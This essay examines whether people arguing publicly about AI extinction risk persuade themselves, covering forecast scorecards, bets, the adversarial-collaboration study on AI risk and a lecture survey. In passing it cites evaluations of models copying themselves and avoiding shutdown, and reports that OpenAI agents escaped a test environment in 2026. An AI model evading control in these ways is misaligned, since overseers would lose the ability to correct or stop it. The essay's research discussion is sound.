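| Company | Revenue in 2024 | Revenue in 2025 | Growth in the first half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | $165 billion | $201 billion (up 22%) | 30% |
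| Alphabet, Google's parent | $350 billion | $403 billion (up 15%) | 23% |
| Microsoft | $262 billion | $305 billion (up 17%) | 18% |

Zitron also said Google's target of 500 million users for its Gemini assistant was so unrealistic that Google's chief executive deserved to be fired. According to Luu, Gemini reached 750 million users.

Luu was right to discard near-certain predictions, because they can make a poor forecaster look good. The Brier score, a common measure of accuracy, is the average squared gap between the probability someone gave and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect score is 0, and always saying 50% scores 0.25. Suppose a commentator gives 99% to 100 predictions, of which 95 were bound to come true and five are bold claims that turn out false. His score over all 100 is about 0.05, close to perfect, but on the five bold claims alone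 it is 0.98, close to the worst possible score of 1.

Luu's method also has weaknesses. He let a chatbot choose the sample, had to infer how confident Zitron was from Zitron's insults, and plainly holds him in contempt. He expects his essay to contain errors and has already corrected one about which model a prediction concerned. But he credited Zitron with a prediction that a hostile Reddit list had counted as a miss. It was listed as a prediction that OpenAI would collapse, but Zitron had said that OpenAI would either collapse or raise much more money, and it raised the money.

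Nobody appears to have scored a risk advocate's statements on the same scale. Ben Garfinkel criticised Yudkowsky's forecasting record on the Effective Altruism Forum in 2022, citing among other things his early expectation that nanotechnology would arrive by about 2010 and threaten humanity. But Garfinkel selected dramatic failures rather than sampling all of Yudkowsky's predictions. The *AI 2027* team has come closest to a full scorecard. It graded its own forecasts for 2025 and judged that measurable progress had run at roughly 65% of the pace in its scenario. The team deserves credit for publishing an unflattering number, but outsiders should repeat the grading. Until someone scores Yudkowsky and other leading advocates this way, a comparison of the two camps' accuracy would mostly compare checked claims with unchecked ones.

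### Bets that came due

People who bet have to agree beforehand on what would count as being wrong. In February 2022 Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, set out his disagreement with Yudkowsky about how soon an AI could win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians. Christiano put the chance that an AI would be capable of this by the 2025 contest below 8%, and Yudkowsky put it at 16% or more. Christiano expected AI to improve fairly smoothly, while Yudkowsky thought sudden jumps were more likely.

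In July 2025 OpenAI and Google DeepMind each announced that a model had scored 35 points out of 42, enough for gold. Yudkowsky had given this result twice the probability that Christiano had, so an observer who had trusted them equally should now favour Yudkowsky by about two to one on this subject. Failure would have been much weaker evidence for Christiano, because his probability of failure, 92%, was only about 1.1 times Yudkowsky's 84%. Christiano had also given only a 4% chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem, and neither company's model solved the sixth and last. We cannot tell from the bet who is right about extinction. Both men worry about it, and both had put the chance of a gold medal below 50%.

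The economist Bryan Caplan, a skeptic, gave ChatGPT one of his exams in January 2023, and it got a D. He then bet Matthew Barnett that no AI would earn A's on nearly all of a set of his exams before 2029. Two months later, GPT-4 got an A on the same exam. Caplan admitted that he expected to lose the bet, and wrote that AI enthusiasts had cried wolf for decades and GPT-4 was the wolf. He changed his mind about the technology quickly and in public, though he had been making the claim for only a few months and his career did not depend on it.

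Bets on extinction are harder to arrange, because anyone who correctly predicted it could not collect. Caplan and Yudkowsky solved this in 2017 by paying the pessimist first. Caplan gave Yudkowsky $100, and Yudkowsky will owe him $200, adjusted for inflation, if hostile AI has not ended the world by 1 January 2030. Ignoring the value of having the money early, Yudkowsky breaks even if he thinks the chance of doom by then is 50%. But he has the use of the money for thirteen years, so even if he thought the chance was zero, the bet would amount to a loan at about 5.5% interest above inflation, which some borrowers would accept. The bet is therefore much weaker evidence of his beliefs than it seems.

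Someone can lose a bet on a narrow claim and keep believing the larger one for the rest of his life. Paul Ehrlich, the biologist who wrote *The Population Bomb* (1968), is a single example. In 1980 he bet the economist Julian Simon that five metals would become more expensive over the next ten years. They became cheaper, and Ehrlich paid. Luu sees the same pattern in Ehrlich as in Zitron, because Ehrlich went on predicting disaster after several disasters had failed to arrive. In 1971 he had said he would take even money that England would not exist by 2000. In 2015 he said of his 1968 book that his language "would be even more apocalyptic today."

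### Changes of mind

Some well-known people have revised their views about AI publicly. The table gives the reasons they offered, which may not be the whole explanation.

| Person | Earlier statement | Later statement | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eliezer Yudkowsky | 1996–2000: people should build superintelligence as soon as possible | From 2001: it will be dangerous unless someone works out how to make it safe | He stopped assuming that a sufficiently intelligent mind would discover what is right and do it |
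| Geoffrey Hinton | Before 2023: AI smarter than people is 30 to 50 years away, or more | May 2023: 5 to 20 years, without much confidence | Language models had become surprisingly capable, and copies of a digital model can share what each one learns |
| Yoshua Bengio | Before 2023: human-level AI is decades or even centuries away | July 2023: it could be a few years or decades away | The abilities of ChatGPT and its successors |
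| Daniel Kokotajlo | April 2025: even chance of human-level general AI by 2028 | November 2025: around 2030, with much uncertainty; April 2026: sooner again | Progress was slower than his scenario, and then the length of tasks that AIs could complete grew faster than expected |
| François Chollet, who created the ARC-AGI reasoning puzzles | Before 2025: human-level general AI is about ten years away | August 2025: about five years | Newer models could adapt to unfamiliar problems |

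In April 2026, according to YesPress, Marcus called Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, "the single biggest advance in AI since the LLM" (large language model). PulseAugur lists an essay of his with a similar title. The praise is striking because he wrote in 2022 that deep learning was hitting a wall, but his position shifted less than the headline suggested. He has argued for years that neural networks need help from conventional, rule-based software, and Claude Code surrounds a language model with such software. He can therefore admire it without abandoning his main criticism, and he still says that human-level general AI is nowhere close.

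Nearly all of these revisions concern how soon AI will become powerful. New models gave everyone fresh evidence on that question, which people could cite when they revised their dates. Kokotajlo moved his forecast later and then earlier while still thinking that AI might well kill everyone, just as Marcus praised a product while remaining a capability skeptic. Such a change is much easier than leaving one's camp, because the person's allies can accept it as a correction.

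Yudkowsky, Hinton and Bengio made larger changes to their views, and each was in a fairly good position to do so. Yudkowsky was in his early twenties and had few followers to disappoint. Hinton was 75 and leaving Google. Bengio had a secure university post, although he told the BBC in 2023 that he felt "lost" over his life's work. All three became more worried, and this made them more prominent. Their cases therefore don't show whether public figures can admit mistakes when doing so makes them less interesting to journalists.

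Bengio is a partial example. In 2023 he put the chance of a catastrophe at about 20%. In January 2026 he told *Fortune* that he had become much more optimistic over the previous year because his research pointed to a technical solution. He had founded the nonprofit LawZero to pursue that research, so the more hopeful view also suits his organisation. As with the salaries and companies described earlier, this is a reason to check the research, but it does not show that he has persuaded himself.

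None of the risk skeptics discussed here seems to have made a comparable move toward fearing extinction in 2025 or 2026. LeCun said after the Hugging Face attack that he was not worried at all. This might be because nothing has happened that should change a careful skeptic's mind, or because skeptics have hardened their views.

Published probabilities can also stay the same while the reasoning behind them changes. Hinton told the BBC in December 2024 that AI had a 10–20% chance of wiping out humanity within thirty years, having earlier said 10%. He had explained that year that his own estimate was above 50%, and that he gave a lower figure to allow for the views of people he respected who disagreed. The published figures therefore don't show how worried he was, or whether his own estimate had changed.

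Changes are even harder to track when they are small or the people are less famous. Suppose that over three years, four out of 100 commentators announce that they were wrong, 30 shift their estimates ten points in one direction without mentioning it, and another ten lose interest and stop posting. Someone who counts only announcements will conclude that 4% changed, although 44% either shifted their views or left. Announcements will also overrepresent dramatic conversions, because people rarely write articles about a campaigner whose estimate falls from 40% to 30%.

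People may also change how they word their predictions. After one of his dated forecasts began to look wrong, Zitron wrote that it "isn't super useful to attach things to time", though he said he stood by the prediction. Luu found that he made relatively few dated claims after that. By mid-2026 Zitron had admitted that the models had improved to a limited degree, after writing in January that they were basically the same as a year before. Dropping dates can be a sensible response to uncertainty, and that may have been Zitron's reason, but it also makes predictions harder to disprove. A pause campaigner who used to say "by 2030" and now says "eventually" has made the same change, which a reader would notice only by comparing her old and new posts.

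## Whether argument with opponents moves either camp

Most of the well-known changes of mind about AI followed the release of new models rather than a conversation with an opponent. But if preparing only one side of a case distorts people's views, talking to a good opponent ought to help. A campaigner could hear the arguments she has neglected from a well-informed skeptic and end up somewhere between her old view and his. If neither of them moved, an observer might suspect that both had talked themselves into their positions.

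The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how people predict events, has run two projects in which people who disagreed about AI argued for months. They barely changed their views in either project. Most participants were not public campaigners.

### Two projects and very little movement

The first project, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, ran from June to October 2022. Hadshar, in a post written with the institute, reports that 169 people took part, of whom 89 were experts and 80 were superforecasters, generalists with a record of accurate predictions in forecasting tournaments. The organisers rewarded participants for sharing persuasive arguments. Even so, neither group persuaded the other much. The median AI expert put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%.

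Some readers thought the tournament was not a fair test of argument. The blogger Scott Alexander suspected that many participants had hardly come across the argument that AI could cause human extinction, and had too many other questions to answer. Others suspected that the experts spent too much time with people who agreed with them.

The institute designed its second project to answer these complaints. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find what would change their minds. The study ran in April and May 2023 with 22 participants. The 11 "skeptics" were nine superforecasters and two experts who had taken part in the tournament, given AI extinction a chance below 1%, and explained their reasons well. The 11 "concerned" participants were AI safety researchers and generalist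 researchers whom the organisers expected to give a chance above 10%. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project, recommended some of them and approved others.

The project lasted eight weeks. The skeptics began by reading a series of essays on why this century might be the most important in history. Everyone argued on a private forum. Every two weeks, each participant also had a video call with someone from the other group, and each had to summarise the other's views. Most skeptics also attended question sessions with specialists from Google DeepMind, a British government research agency and Open Philanthropy. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

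Participants estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning that humanity would die out or that its population or economy would stay below a very low level for at least a million years.

| | Skeptics at the start | Skeptics at the end | Concerned at the start | Concerned at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 0.10% | 0.12% | 25% | 20% |
| Mean | 0.54% | 0.46% | 28.4% | 23.8% |
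| Lowest | 0.0000001% | 0.0001% | 4% | 2.4% |
| Highest | 3% | 2% | 65% | 55% |

The gap between the medians shrank from about 25 percentage points to 20, and nearly all of the change came from the concerned group. In odds, the median concerned participant's estimate was about 330 times the median skeptic's at the start and about 210 times at the end. Five skeptics raised their estimates and four lowered them, so the skeptics' median rose while their mean fell. (One more raised an estimate only to correct a typing error.) In the concerned group, six people lowered their estimates and nobody raised one.

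Three of the six who lowered their estimates said that governments and the public had taken AI more seriously than they had expected. GPT-4 had just come out, and regulators were starting to respond. One of the three halved an estimate of 60%, partly for this reason. A fourth participant had come to understand better how often other species died out after humans appeared. A fifth moved some probability from catastrophe to an AI takeover that would fall short of catastrophe, and the sixth gave no reason. The three who pointed to the news might have lowered their estimates just as far without talking to any skeptics. The project had no comparison group that followed the news without the discussions, so nobody can say how much the discussions contributed.

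Misunderstanding does not seem to explain the result. At the end of the study, Rosenberg and colleagues asked participants for the three best arguments on each side, and each group described the other's arguments much as the other group did. Most participants were satisfied with their opponents, though three members of the concerned group were not. In the debating experiments described earlier, people came up with more arguments for their own side, whereas these forecasters could list the other side's arguments and still did not find them convincing.

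The journal *Risk Analysis* published a version in December 2025 with a more pessimistic title, *Belief updating in AI-risk debates: Exploring the limits of adversarial collaboration*, according to Longterm Wiki's *Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk*.

### What would change their minds

Rosenberg and colleagues also asked the two groups to look for cruxes, events that would change someone's estimate of the risk by happening or not happening. Almost all the questions had to have an answer by 2030. Participants and staff suggested about 250. For the best of them, each participant estimated the chance of the event and the chance of an existential catastrophe if it happened. Rosenberg and colleagues could then calculate how likely the participant would think a catastrophe was if the event didn't happen.

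The question that would do most to narrow the gap was about METR, the nonprofit that tests AI models. It asked whether METR or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading models could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down "in the wild". The effect on a typical pair, whom the researchers call Blake and Yael, shows how little even this question would do:

| | Blake (skeptic) | Yael (concerned) | Gap between them |
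|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate of catastrophe now | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 points |
| Estimate if METR finds these abilities | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 points |
| Estimate if it does not | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 points |
| Chance that METR finds them | 15% | 31.5% | |

Blake and Yael's combined estimate of the chance that METR finds these abilities is about 22%. The gap they should expect afterwards is therefore

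0.22 × 30.3 + 0.78 × 19.2 ≈ 21.6 points,

about one point less than now. Rosenberg and colleagues, who score disagreement on a logarithmic scale, put the reduction at 5.35%, or 1.22 points. The pair would come closer only if METR found nothing, because Yael would then worry less. If METR did find dangerous abilities, Yael's estimate would rise by almost eight points while Blake's would barely move, and they would be further apart than before. OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment in July 2026, which bears on the question, but the escape alone does not answer it, since an evaluator would have to find all three abilities.

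Skeptics also have a mathematical reason to expect to move so little. People should not expect, on average, to change their minds in a particular direction, because if they did, they should change them now. A skeptic whose estimate is 0.1% can therefore give at most a 10% chance to any news that would raise it to 1%, since if she thought such news was more likely, her estimate should already be higher. A skeptic who expects to move little may be stubborn, but a consistent person with a low estimate would expect the same.

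Each group said it would respond mainly to its own side. The median concerned participant's estimate would drop to 6% if at least three of five named alignment researchers, among them Nate Soares, halved their own estimates, and would otherwise be about 32%. The median skeptic's estimate would stay at 0.1% either way. News that superforecasters had become more worried would move the median skeptic from 0.1% to 1%, but it mattered much less to the concerned group. Rosenberg and colleagues think participants were mostly treating their peers as a source of information, reasoning that if people they trust have changed their minds, there is probably good evidence they haven't seen themselves. But they could not rule out plain deference to friends and colleagues, because the forecasts alone cannot distinguish it from trust.

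Surprises about the speed of AI progress would hardly matter to either group. If AI solved certain new mathematical problems by 2030, the median skeptic's estimate of the risk would rise from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the median concerned participant's would fall from 24% to 20%. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters expected an AI to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035, and experts expected it in 2030. Models reached that standard in July 2025. You On AI Field Guide's *Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, a secondary source, says that a follow-up in September 2025 found that both groups had badly underestimated progress, and that superforecasters had given only a 9.7% probability to benchmark results that had since happened. This error is a good reason to trust the superforecasters' near-term AI forecasts less. It does not show that they should have become much more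 afraid, because the skeptics in the second project already gave a 90% chance to AI that would outperform people at nearly all economically relevant mental work by 2100, but doubted that such AI would kill everyone.

People are also poor at predicting what would change their minds. The concerned participants expected new AI policies to make little difference to their estimates, yet policy news was the most common reason they gave for lowering them. In one exercise, they estimated the chance of catastrophe if AIs killed large and increasing numbers of people in two separate events. Their median estimate was 37% when they had about ten minutes to think, but 17%, below the group's starting point, when they spent about an hour. Some may have reasoned that disasters on that scale would force governments to act. One participant answered 90% and another answered 6%.

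### Why a stalemate is hard to interpret

Refusing to change one's view is not enough to show self-persuasion. Superforecasters have little reason to defend a position on AI. Rosenberg and colleagues published the participants' comments under aliases, and many of the skeptics regarded their own low forecasts as worryingly high. They still changed their views no more than a public skeptic promoting a book might have.

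The concerned group is a less clear case. Some of its members worked on AI safety, and the organisers had looked for people who could explain the concerned view well, so some may have had plenty of practice at arguing it. The organisers also chose people who disagreed strongly, so the project provides little evidence about the many people with estimates in between.

Different ways of framing the question could produce most of the gap without any bias. The skeptics tended to think of catastrophe as a chain of steps that must all go wrong. If there are five steps and each has a 25% chance, the chance of catastrophe is 0.25⁵, or about 0.1%. The concerned group tended to think of survival as a chain of steps that must all go right. If there are five steps and each has a 95% chance, the chance of survival is 0.95⁵, or about 77%, which leaves a 23% chance of catastrophe. The step probabilities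 are made up, but the results are close to the medians at the start of the project. Both groups could see that the other's reasoning was possible. They disagreed about which chain describes the world, and forum posts could not settle that disagreement.

Over a longer period the groups were closer. The median concerned participant gave a 40% chance that AI would cause at least one of several very bad outcomes within a thousand years, from a collapse in well-being to extinction, and the median skeptic gave 30%. Skeptics expected most of the danger to come later. The median concerned participant expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2045, and the median skeptic expected this in 2450. Public argument that sets "doom" against "science fiction" hides much of this common ground.

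Scientists who do adversarial collaborations on other subjects seem to change their views more often than the AI forecasters did. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% of the scholars who took part said someone's beliefs had changed, 24% said nobody's had, and 41% said it was complicated. These figures are self-reported, and the scholars often had new experiments to discuss, while the AI forecasters had mostly old arguments and a few months of news.

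Nobody has put a comparable group of public advocates and risk skeptics through the same process. If the public figures in such a study moved even less than the forecasters did, that would not prove self-persuasion, because the public figures may have started with stronger views.

### How bias and sound reasoning can give the same answer

The earlier examples used Bayes' rule, which multiplies someone's starting odds by the likelihood ratio of the new evidence. Little (2022), in *Information Theory and Biased Beliefs*, points out that the rule gives only one answer for a given starting belief, piece of evidence and view of how the evidence arises. But an observer who sees only someone's final estimate doesn't know the starting belief, which makes bias hard to detect.

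Suppose a campaigner would have odds of one to nine, or 10%, if she were perfectly fair. She wants her years of campaigning to have been worthwhile, and this wish triples whatever odds she reaches. An engineer who has never campaigned has a fair starting estimate of 25%, or odds of one to three, and no bias at all. Whatever evidence they see, they give the same answer:

| New evidence | Campaigner's odds | Engineer's odds | What both of them report |
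|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1/9 × 3 = 1/3 | 1/3 | 25% |
| Doubles the odds | 1/9 × 2 × 3 = 2/3 | 1/3 × 2 = 2/3 | 40% |
| Halves the odds | 1/9 × ½ × 3 = 1/6 | 1/3 × ½ = 1/6 | 14% |

The campaigner responds to good and bad news just as sensibly as the engineer does. No debate, interview or survey of their current views could reveal which of them is biased. The same holds for a risk skeptic who divides his odds by three out of pride. If a fair estimate were 10%, he would report 3.6%, as would an unbiased person who had started at 3.6%.

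In the earlier example of the two commentators, the advocate was biased in weighing each argument. An unbiased person with the same starting belief would drift just as far if he sincerely thought the arguments for catastrophe strong and the arguments against it weak. Showing that the advocate was biased would therefore require knowing how strong the arguments are, which is what the two camps disagree about.

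One way around this is to find out what people thought before they had a motive, because their current opinions aren't enough. If the campaigner had written down an estimate of 10% before she joined, an observer could see that it had risen, but not yet why.

One way to test for motivated reasoning is to give people a message that should not change an unbiased person's trust in its source. Thaler (2020), in *The Fake News Effect*, used this test on political beliefs. He told people that their median guess about a fact was too high or too low, and asked how likely the source of the message was to be truthful. By definition, an unbiased person thinks the true answer is equally likely to be above or below her median. She should therefore expect a truthful source and a false one to be equally likely to say "higher", and hearing it should not change her trust in the source. If she trusts the source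 more when it says "higher" than when it says "lower", she is being influenced by what she would like to be true. Thaler found this pattern on immigration, crime, climate change and gun laws, among other topics.

The method could work for AI if the questions had checkable answers. Researchers might ask people to guess what share of AI researchers in a particular survey gave extinction at least a 10% chance. If risk advocates thought a message saying "higher" had a 60% chance of being true and one saying "lower" had a 45% chance, while risk skeptics gave the reverse, both camps would show motivated reasoning. The test would not show whether arguing had caused it, because someone who joined a campaign out of fear might already have had the same bias when they joined.

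More analytical people may be less biased. *Bayesian or biased?* compared how people updated their political beliefs with how an unbiased Bayesian would have. People who scored higher on a test of analytic thinking tended to come closer to the unbiased answer, and there was little sign that their skill made political bias worse. This doesn't fit easily with the earlier finding that the most knowledgeable politics students were the most one-sided. But knowledge of a subject is different from skill at reasoning, and a professional advocate may have plenty of both.

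### Newcomers and experts at a Harvard lecture

Argument moves some listeners. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports a survey of people who came to hear Soares speak at Harvard on 11 March 2026. His talk was about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which he co-wrote, so he was helping to measure the effect of his own argument. Soares spoke for about 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him for 35 minutes, raising objections he had collected from colleagues and from people in AI safety. The audience asked questions for another 13 minutes.

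About 180 people came, and 89 of them answered anonymous surveys both before and after. They estimated the chance that AI would cause extinction or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment, assuming that companies carried on largely unimpeded. This assumption probably raised the figures. The median answer was already in the range 40–60% before anyone spoke, and afterwards it was in the range 60–80%. After the event, people also said how much they had known about the subject beforehand:

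| Familiarity with the arguments | People | Moved up | Moved down | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert, by their own account | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

(One other person had heard nothing about the subject.)

The trend is clear for the first three groups. People who had heard the arguments before moved less, perhaps because they had already taken them into account. Familiar and unfamiliar attendees gave similar estimates before the talk, so higher starting estimates do not explain why the experts did not change theirs.

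The result for experts is much weaker than it looks. Two of the ten lowered their estimates, but two people moving at random would both move down a quarter of the time. It is also unremarkable that none moved up. If experts had the same 22% chance of moving up as the next most familiar group, none of the ten would do so about 8% of the time. Kestin and Soares suggest that experts may have been better able to engage with some of Kestin's objections, such as the idea that models trained on human writing could be easier to align. That is possible, but ten self-described experts are not enough to show it.

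The share of the audience who were very or completely confident in their estimates also rose, from 17% to 28%, and the increase was largest among those who had known little. An hour of mostly one speaker's arguments was enough to do this, but nobody surveyed the audience again to see whether it lasted. Some may have given higher figures to be polite to the speaker, even though the survey was anonymous. No risk skeptic gave a matching lecture, which might have moved newcomers just as far in the other direction.

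This evidence is about listeners and is of little use for judging whether speakers persuade themselves, since nobody measured Soares's own estimate before and after the event. But it suggests that opponents in a long dispute move so little partly because they have already heard the arguments. An advocate who wins over a room of newcomers may also take their reaction as a sign that the case is strong, when it mainly shows that the case was new to them.

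### A study that could settle it

A test of self-persuasion needs a comparison group of similar people who have not argued in public. Researchers could create one by randomly choosing when volunteers start, though they can't randomly assign people to campaign for ten years.

Suppose a pause group recruits volunteers who all want to speak at events and to the press. Half start speaking at once, and the other half first spend six months on jobs such as booking rooms and keeping accounts. Both halves chose the cause and get the same weekly summary of AI news, so neither selection nor news should explain a difference between them. If the speakers' risk estimates drift away from the others' over those six months, speaking is the likely cause. Researchers could test this again by checking whether the second half's estimates also begin to drift once they start speaking.

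The researchers would do the same with new risk skeptics, such as people who have just agreed to write columns or appear on podcasts arguing that fear of extinction is misplaced. This would be harder because skeptics have no equivalent of PauseAI's sign-up list. It would still be worth the effort, because if the study covered only one camp, the other would soon use it against them.

| What to measure | When | What it would help to separate |
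|---|---|---|
| Anonymous p(doom) by 2100, and confidence in it | Before anyone speaks, then at 3, 6, 12 and 24 months | Hardening from a view held all along |
| The same questions answered by name, for a random half | At each of these dates | A changed belief from a changed public statement |
| Forecasts that come due within a year, with prizes for accuracy | Before anyone speaks, then every six months | Learning from mere confidence |
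| Thaler's question about "higher" and "lower" messages | Before anyone speaks, then at 6 and 12 months | Motive from a different starting belief |
| What events would change the estimate, and by how much | Before anyone speaks | Responding to evidence from explaining it away |

The researchers would also have to follow people who quit, since departures alone can make a group look more certain.

To have an 80% chance of detecting a small shift of 0.2 standard deviations, the study would need about 390 people in each half of each camp. That number would fall to about 140 if researchers had everyone's earlier answers and these had a correlation of 0.8 with the later ones. If one in ten of PauseAI's roughly 100 weekly sign-ups took part, finding the 280 people needed for that camp would take about seven months. Smaller groups could detect larger effects, and a first study of 50 speakers and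 50 others would still provide more data than anyone has now.

After a year, the researchers could pair advocates with skeptics for a few weeks of structured discussion to test whether opponents can undo any drift. A control group, which the 2023 project lacked, would do the same reading without the conversations. *There should be a public adversarial collaboration on AI x-risk*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, proposes a similar exchange in front of an audience. A public event would be more interesting, but conceding a point would be more embarrassing. The best plan might be to have half of the pairs talk in private and half in public, and see whether the private pairs change their views more.

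None of this would show what happened to people who have been arguing for decades. No one can give Yudkowsky or LeCun a six-month delay, and any record of what they believed before they first argued about AI is too thin to serve as a baseline. Researchers could still ask these veterans Thaler's question and record now what each says would change their estimate. The 2023 project already has such a record for 22 people, and most of its questions will have answers by the end of 2030. If METR and similar groups have found none of the dangerous abilities by then, someone can ask Yael whether the estimate really has fallen from 22.9% to 19.4%.

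## Whether outsiders' testimony is less shaped than insiders'

No existing study can show how far arguing for a position shifts people's own views. Meanwhile, a viewer who sees an Anthropic researcher and a pause campaigner in the same news bulletin has to decide how much weight to give each person's word. She can at least compare the pressures on them.

In the table below, "measured" means somebody has counted or surveyed something, "documented" means at least one case is on record, and "conjectured" means the entry is a reasonable guess. The last column includes capability skeptics such as Gary Marcus as well as people who doubt the danger.

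| | Lab employees | Pause campaigners | Commentators who expect catastrophe | Skeptics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Money at stake | OpenAI stock pay averaged $1.5 million in 2025 (measured) | Nothing for most volunteers (conjectured) | Up to about $600,000 a year at MIRI (documented) | Company shares for some, subscriptions for others (documented) |
| Speaking in public | Most seldom do (conjectured) | Regularly, usually for a group (documented) | Constantly, under their own names (documented) | Constantly; Marcus published 474 posts in about four years (measured) |
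| Freedom to choose the position | Free to choose the employer, less free to contradict it (conjectured) | Chose the cause (documented) | Chose the position (documented) | Chose the position (documented) |
| Limits on what they may say | Contracts, including a lifelong ban on criticism at OpenAI until 2024 (documented) | The group's agreed demands (conjectured) | Publishers' and donors' wishes (conjectured) | Publishers' wishes, and investors' for founders (conjectured) |
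| Cost of leaving | Unvested shares (documented) | Friends and a sense of purpose (conjectured) | Reputation, readers and sometimes a salary (conjectured) | Reputation and readers (conjectured) |
| Social circle | Colleagues who have made the same bet (documented) | Fellow campaigners (conjectured) | Allied researchers and donors (conjectured) | Like-minded readers and academics (conjectured) |
| Whether the view came first | Probably varies by company (conjectured) | Yes for Emma, the bartender who joined Pull The Plug (documented) | Yes for Yudkowsky (documented) | Yes for LeCun, before he founded AMI Labs (documented) |

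Only two of the 28 entries are based on a count, and one of those covers a single writer. The table helps show which pressures differ between the groups, but adding up a score for each column would be a mistake.

### Where lab employees are under more pressure

The clearest difference between insiders and outsiders is money. OpenAI's stock awards averaged $1.5 million per employee in 2025, across a staff of about 4,000, according to Fortune (2026), citing the *Wall Street Journal*. That is two and a half times what MIRI paid Yudkowsky in 2024 and more than six times what it paid Soares. OpenAI has also given research and engineering staff one-off bonuses, some of which CTech reports were worth several million dollars.

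An employee with shares gets richer if other people believe in the company, but a single remark hardly affects the share price. If an engineer with $1.5 million in stock gave an interview that cut OpenAI's value by a tenth of one per cent, she would lose $1,500. Her job and future awards are worth far more, so the strongest financial pressure on her is probably to hold a view that lets her stay.

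Insiders' testimony isn't shaped only by money either. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has no equity in the company and a salary of about $76,000, according to Fortune. He would still find it extremely hard to withdraw his public commitment to the company's success.

Leaving a lab can be expensive. Jacob Coxon told Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, that he resigned from Anthropic after four months, two months before any of his shares there would have vested. He still holds shares in OpenAI, presumably the ones he has pledged to donate. Mills notes that researchers who resigned from Google over safety had worked there for years and had presumably secured their shares already. New staff therefore have a strong reason to stay for at least a few months, and senior staff can leave with much more.

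Lab employees have also had less freedom to speak. In May 2024 the journalist Kelsey Piper described OpenAI's exit agreement. According to her account, which Willison reproduces on his blog, departing staff who signed it could never criticise the company again or even acknowledge that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused to sign, or who broke the agreement, could lose all the shares they had already earned, probably worth millions of dollars. Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees* quotes Altman's reply that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity, that the provision should not have been in its documents, and that he had not known about it.

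Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) reports that OpenAI backed down within about a week, releasing most former employees from their non-disparagement agreements and promising not to cancel their shares. According to Quartz, the release did not cover people whose agreements also stopped OpenAI from criticising them.

Such agreements make silence hard to interpret. Some companies used to state on their websites that they had never received a secret order to hand over client data, so that customers could infer from the statement's removal that an order had arrived. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* applies this idea to former staff, because few of them had publicly confirmed that they were free to talk.

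Suppose a listener thinks there is a 20% chance that a lab is hiding a serious safety problem. Suppose also that a former employee who knew of one would have a 40% chance of speaking out if she were free to, and a 5% chance if she would lose her shares for it. If she says nothing, the listener should lower his estimate to 13% if she was free to speak, but only to 19% if she would have lost her shares. Before May 2024, the public could therefore learn very little from the fact that most former OpenAI employees were not complaining.

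Some insiders now speak bluntly. In September 2026, while leading Anthropic's Alignment Science team, Evan Hubinger wrote that the company still had no plan for keeping superintelligence under human control, as Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reported.

In his resignation post, which Yeniçağ's *Kan donduran Aİ itirafi* carries in Turkish, Coxon wrote that many executives and senior researchers choose their words carefully in the press to sound sensible but admit their fear in private. This is one man's account, but if it is accurate, those people's public statements understate their worry, and they have not talked themselves into feeling safe.

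Insiders may have estimated the danger honestly and still persuaded themselves that their work reduces it. Coxon wrote that people at Anthropic understand the risks but believe they have to get there first because nobody else will behave responsibly. He told Mills that there sometimes seemed to be "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China, which helped people justify pushing ahead. A campaigner could make a similar mistake by estimating the danger carefully and then overrating the chance that a pause would work.

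### Where outsiders are under more pressure

Most lab employees can change their minds about AI risk without anyone noticing. An engineer who revises her estimate of the risk is still just as good an engineer, but a commentator may be known mainly for his opinion on it.

Commentators also argue far more often than most employees do, and in the debating experiments, arguing shifted people's beliefs even when nobody was paid for the right opinion. So the evidence that arguing changes people is better than the evidence that salaries do, at least in the settings researchers have tested.

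A campaigner who chose her cause can't attribute what she has said to an employer, but the 39-laboratory replication gives little reason to think that this alone strengthens her belief. An employee who defends her company's safety policy at a conference is more like a debater assigned a side. She knows the company would have sent someone to defend it whatever the truth was, and this might remind her to distrust her own speech, a reminder the campaigner lacks.

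The best argument for trusting outsiders' testimony is that they have little to gain. A volunteer can leave a pause group at any time without losing income. Risk advocates have reason to hope they are wrong, since they expect to die with everyone else if they are right, and many are technology enthusiasts who would love to see AI cure diseases. Risk skeptics with secure university posts can say what they like. Outsiders also don't need a communications department's approval to publish a blog post.

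Outsiders also adapt what they say to their audience, so I would not call them frank. Dean Ball, who writes about AI policy, said on the *80,000 Hours Podcast* that he first supported open-source AI because he feared that a few companies would become too powerful. His articles mostly stressed innovation, which he also believed in, because that argument made more sense to readers at the time.

Hoping to be wrong is also a weaker safeguard against self-persuasion than it sounds. An advocate can sincerely want AI not to cause a disaster and still hate to admit that their warnings were mistaken.

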